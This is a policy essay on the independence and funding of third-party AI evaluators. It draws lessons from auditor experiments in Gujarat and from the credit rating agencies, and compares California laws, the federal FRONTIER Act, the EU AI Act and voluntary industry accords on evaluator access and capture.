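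Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators. This reasonably explains why Anthropic pays, but not why it started with a firm that sells Anthropic's products.

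### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to choose and pay a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and sent the readings to the regulator.

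On average, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably hadn't taken all the readings they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system with four changes:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
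- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. They usually came within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

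To score accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the back-check reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. Auditor readings that exactly matched the back-checks scored zero.

Back-checks at plants under the old system showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59% of the plants over it. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) fell just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks found it.

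The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The same auditors behaved differently when the plant couldn't choose, pay or replace them, so the improvement wasn't just due to more honest auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back. Plants had good reason to take accurate reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the study.

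The plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could still pay its auditor on the side. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An auditor paid too little can't afford to measure anything. They also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

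### What carries over to AI

The most relevant finding for AI is that the same Gujarat auditors were much more honest under one system than the other, because evaluators and developers often answer questions about conflicts of interest by pointing to the integrity of the people involved. AI evaluators probably start from a far better position than auditors who invented readings, so they have less room to improve, but the same incentives could still affect their judgement calls.

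The lottery is harder to copy in AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat alone had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, perhaps two or three of which can run a given specialist test. A lottery between two candidates still takes the choice away from the developer, but both evaluators know they will probably meet the same developer again next year.

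Having few clients also weakens back-checks. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it audited 15 and falsified every report, and inspectors had a 20% chance of checking each one and always recognised a false report, its chance of going undetected for the year would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. For an AI evaluator that falsified five assessments a year, the chance would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To reduce that to 4%, inspectors would have to check about half of its assessments.

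AI back-checks would also be less conclusive, because competent evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, while competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating. If pay depended on agreement with a checker, evaluators might avoid difficult questions or try to guess what the checker would say. It would be safer to check the parts with fairly clear answers, for instance by rerunning some tests on the same version of the model and having other people grade a sample of the transcripts. The flat fee would be easy to keep.

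The biggest difference is that a Gujarat plant couldn't lawfully turn away its assigned auditor, and it risked closure if it failed to submit an audit. An AI developer can usually refuse an evaluator or approve only some of its team. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's November agreements in many cases let it approve each member of an assessor's team. A pool that pays evaluators but still lets developers decide whom to admit would therefore have changed almost nothing for METR, because METR never depended on the fee.

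### The rating agencies' mistake

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators.

Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that the desire for business did affect ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other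 by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. AI evaluators could easily do the same, so that a developer couldn't withhold the fee after seeing an unfavorable draft, though it could still hire someone else next time. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors in any industry.

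The usual reply is that AI has too few experts to be strict about ties to developers. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. He is surely right, because a rule against anyone who has ever worked for a developer, or has friends at one, would leave hardly anyone to evaluate AI systems.

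The scarcity of qualified evaluators is a reason to accept past jobs and friendships, but not to let the developer pick the evaluator, pay it and decide whether it comes back. A former OpenAI employee with no remaining shares could work for a fund or a government just as well as for a firm that OpenAI hires. Scarcity is also a reason to be stricter about the ties that an evaluator can avoid, such as shares, job talks during an assessment and side business with the developer.

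Scarcity should also give evaluators some bargaining power, now that six large companies have promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators have tried to use that power together through the open letter, but a developer who dislikes their terms can turn to a consultancy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, so developers seem willing to accept rules about individuals, though they have been slower to give up the choice of evaluator.

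### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Leading AI companies would pay into it, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by Koivula and Tlaie's estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods, rotate assessors after a fixed period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

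The sums look affordable. If six companies each paid in at those rates, the fund would have between $60 million and $300 million a year. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate audit, their AAL-2, at about $1 million or more, so even $60 million a year would pay for dozens, if there were enough qualified people to do them. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, several times what it would pay into the fund.

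However, capital spending is a poor basis for the contribution. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company could owe very little, because rent isn't capital spending. A levy on all computing spending, whether the machines are owned or rented, would be harder to avoid.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, since the Forum already has a smaller fund for safety research. But the Forum's members are the companies under assessment, so they shouldn't also have enough votes to choose the fund's directors or write its definition of a qualified assessor. And if a company could stop contributing after a bad report, the fund would have the same problem as an evaluator that could lose a client over one. To prevent this, companies could commit several years' money in advance,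 with no right to withdraw it.

A successful fund could create a new kind of dependence. If it paid for nearly all assessments, an evaluator who annoyed the fund's managers would have few other sources of work. Donor-funded groups and government institutes should therefore keep operating outside the fund, even if they duplicate some work.

Rotation also has drawbacks when the field is this small. METR's researchers have learned a lot about the companies' internal systems over several years, and a replacement would need months to catch up. The fund could let a specialist stay for a few assessments and use the lottery to pick a second evaluator, who would rerun part of the work each time. The first evaluator would then know that someone the developer hadn't chosen was going to check its work.

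The fund would work only if companies promised to give its evaluators access. Contributing companies would have to accept whichever evaluator the fund sent, and could object only on narrow grounds, such as a security problem or recent work for a competitor. The fund would decide whether an objection was valid. Companies that already say they want pooled funding could sign this promise before the fund has raised any money, and Anthropic would be the obvious one to ask first.

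## What should law require of evaluators and developers?

A company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient, including a promise to give access to evaluators paid from a common fund. A law could give evaluators a right to see models and records, require developers to undergo evaluation, set standards for evaluators, and forbid companies from punishing evaluators for what they find. No law now in force in California or the European Union does all of this.

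### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an IVO. An executive order later that month moved the deadline for the criteria to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods and independence. An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

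SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right of access. Each IVO must send the state an annual report on its own methods and funding, but not on what it found in anyone's model. The main reason to hire one is probably legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A more ambitious earlier version would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

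The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory but narrow. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a check of whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, but not an academic's jailbreak test.

The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has stricter independence rules than AEF-1 in some respects. Auditors can't check their own work or assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while working on the audit, which would rule out talks like those Bak-Coleman reported during METR's November review. But legislators dropped an earlier ban on joining the client within 12 months of the audit, so an auditor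 can start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit is over.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and files a description of its services, standards and certificates. The law requires each audit team as a whole to have the necessary skills, but the agency doesn't have to check this before it lists the auditor, so registration isn't a test of competence. Audit reports must describe any material gaps in access, which is useful, but they go to the client and not to the public. The law protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report the auditor, but this protection doesn't extend to an auditor whom a developer punishes for an unfavorable report.

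### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom's order also convened four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. They would replace the voluntary system with a compulsory one. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

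The state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked sufficient independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to consider assigning evaluators itself, so that companies no longer pick their own.

The experts would extend SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might cover some evaluators who work inside a developer. They would also give companies 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would let state officials order a dangerous model shut down and limit the use of AI to design new AI.

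The experts suggest funding a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This seems poorly targeted, because it would widen the price gap between thorough and superficial audits. A flat charge on developers could raise the same money without taxing the extra days an auditor spends on a strange result.

None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

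### How a licensed verifier would work

The most detailed plan for licensed verifiers is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create an annual outside audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and would have an IVO judge the harder question of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

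The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers owe the annual audit if, over three years, they have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. They must also hire an IVO if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the process:

1. An organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for a licence. It submits its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and a plan for keeping its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry.
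2. A developer hires one of the licensed IVOs.
3. The IVO gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO must report any important limit on its work.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
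6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. If a redaction looks excessive, the US attorney general or a participating state's can ask the Under Secretary to check it against the original.
7. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

Simultaneous delivery would be the biggest change from current practice, because the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft before the government had seen it. The 72-hour rule would also help an evaluator who finds something alarming, since a confidentiality contract wouldn't excuse them from reporting it.

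The process is weaker after a bad report but before an emergency. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day for ignoring a report, but no explicit penalty for replying and then fixing nothing. The Under Secretary's rules could, however, make some corrections compulsory. Fathom (2026), which has promoted the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps early.

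The test an IVO must apply is also strange. A developer passes if its model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the model is expected to bring $2 billion a year in benefits, the developer passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $3 billion and the developer fails. No current evaluation can reliably tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened, so the verdict would depend on the verifier's judgement and the developer's sales forecast.

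The system would start slowly. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. Even if the government licensed an IVO that day, developers could wait until mid-2028 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of that year.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois as targets, and the bill would presumably block much of the California experts' plan too. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined AI package. Wiblin reports that overriding state AI laws is "basically off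 the table" in the current session.

### Europe's powers and the voluntary promises

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest right of access now in force, but the right belongs to the European Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

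The Code of Practice does more for ordinary evaluators. Signing it is voluntary, though developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models.

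After releasing a model, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators if they follow set rules for testing and publishing. The rules can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This is closer to the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024 than anything in the American measures.

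The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that hasn't yet examined a model.

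The 9 November Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is vaguer. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadline, The Next Web reported. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

| Measure | Force | Who it covers | Access | Who may evaluate | Publication |
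|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Law, but optional to use | Auditors that want state designation | No right | Auditors that meet the agency's criteria | No duty to publish findings |
| AB 1405 | Binding from 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | No right, but reports must describe gaps | Registered auditors; no exam | Report goes to the client |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Licensed IVOs; qualified auditors for compliance | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
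| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | Developers of general-purpose models | Commission can demand it | Commission or the experts it appoints | No general duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories | Strongest and least restricted versions after release | Outsiders with relevant expertise and experience | Limited power to delay evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | No enforceable right | No federal licence needed | No enforceable duty |
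| Paris Call | Voluntary | Six countries, ten companies | No enforceable right | No common licence | No enforceable duty |

None of the measures creates a training programme. They ask for qualified people and leave it to others to produce them.

### The case for a mandate

Developers now set the terms of testing. A legal minimum testing period would have given SecureBio grounds to refuse the four days it was given with Astra. Voluntary openness puts the more careful company at a disadvantage, because it bears the burden of providing access and gets the bad headlines, while a secretive rival avoids both. Requiring the same openness of every large developer would remove most of that disadvantage.

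Roughly three in four Californians surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment in the spring said government should require testing of advanced AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The station also reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries that companies will test models for show to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns by contrast that organisations that commission assessments only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

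Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A rule that a developer must have "an audit" invites a superficial one. An audit done for show is much harder to pull off when the evaluator can request any record and must tell the government what it couldn't see. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their work so others can judge its quality, which would make a superficial audit embarrassing for the auditor as well. O'Shaughnessy's point about goodwill is harder to answer, and is a reason to keep voluntary arrangements like METR's alongside a mandate.

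### Too few evaluators and too little science

A mandate could easily require more evaluators than exist. If six developers needed an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, they would need at least 12 reports a year in total, which a few dozen organisations could probably manage if enough of them qualified. California's experts want testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would take far more people.

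The bill's timetable makes the shortage worse. The one-year countdown for all the largest developers starts when the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client, even if that IVO can serve only one of them. It would be safer to count how many developers the licensed IVOs can serve, then apply the deadline first to those whose models pose the greatest risk. The EU Code excuses signatories who search for an evaluator and find none, but this gives a developer little reason to search hard.

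The field may not grow on its own, because few people will train to do evaluations that no one is required to buy. Shea Brown of BABL AI, quoted in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, expects legal pressure to start creating demand soon.

The scientific objection is stronger. Brown calls the field "still the Wild West", with no firm standard for how much testing is enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, including third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks.

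The FRONTIER Act would write the goal into law and leave the methods to verifiers, who would have to keep them current. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this makes the bill resilient to changes in AI. This is a good way to avoid obsolete rules, but it makes developers harder to compare. If two verifiers use different benchmarks, readers can't tell whether the developer with the better report is safer or was just tested on easier benchmarks.

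But much of what evaluators need doesn't depend on unsettled science. Legislators can already require enough time, access to records, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a list of what the evaluator couldn't see. They could leave benchmarks and pass marks to guidance that an agency revises every year.

### How developers could capture their verifiers

Capture happens when a regulator or inspector comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay their IVOs, and a competitive market lets them pick among several sets of methods. IVOs could compete on quality, but they could also compete on leniency, as the credit rating agencies did.

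Fathom replies that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in the real world. This is a weak deterrent when failures are rare. Suppose a lenient IVO has three clients, and each has a 2% chance a year of a catastrophe that a stricter verifier would have prevented. The chance that none of these catastrophes happens in five years is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. The IVO would probably look competent throughout, and might win clients from its stricter rivals.

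The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. This could expose leniency before anyone gets hurt. But these assessments are optional, so an agency short of staff or under political pressure might rarely order them. Random checks on a fixed share of reports would be more reliable.

The revocation rule could also distort honest reports. An IVO can keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. A cautious IVO would therefore list every weakness it could imagine, which might make the important ones hard to find.

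Lawsuits don't give verifiers much reason to be careful either. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Evaluators do need some protection, because a small non-profit couldn't survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster and insurers have little basis for pricing the risk. But the bill's immunity also protects careless verifiers. Liability for gross negligence, capped at a sum that an insurer would cover, would keep small evaluators in business and still give them a reason to read the transcripts.

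Companies can also influence the standards themselves. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, and rivals may catch each other's self-serving suggestions, but the companies share an interest in cheap audits. The pool of advisers is also small. *Trust but Verify* has 13 authors, including Conrad Stosz, who chairs the evaluators' forum, and Tino Cuéllar. Eight days after the paper was published, CalMatters quoted Cuéllar as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

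Having the state assign verifiers, an option California's experts raised, would remove the reward for leniency more directly than any of these rules. But officials could misuse this new power. For example, a governor friendly to one developer could assign it the most lenient verifier. Choosing at random from the licensed IVOs with the right expertise, in a lottery like Gujarat's, would prevent that.
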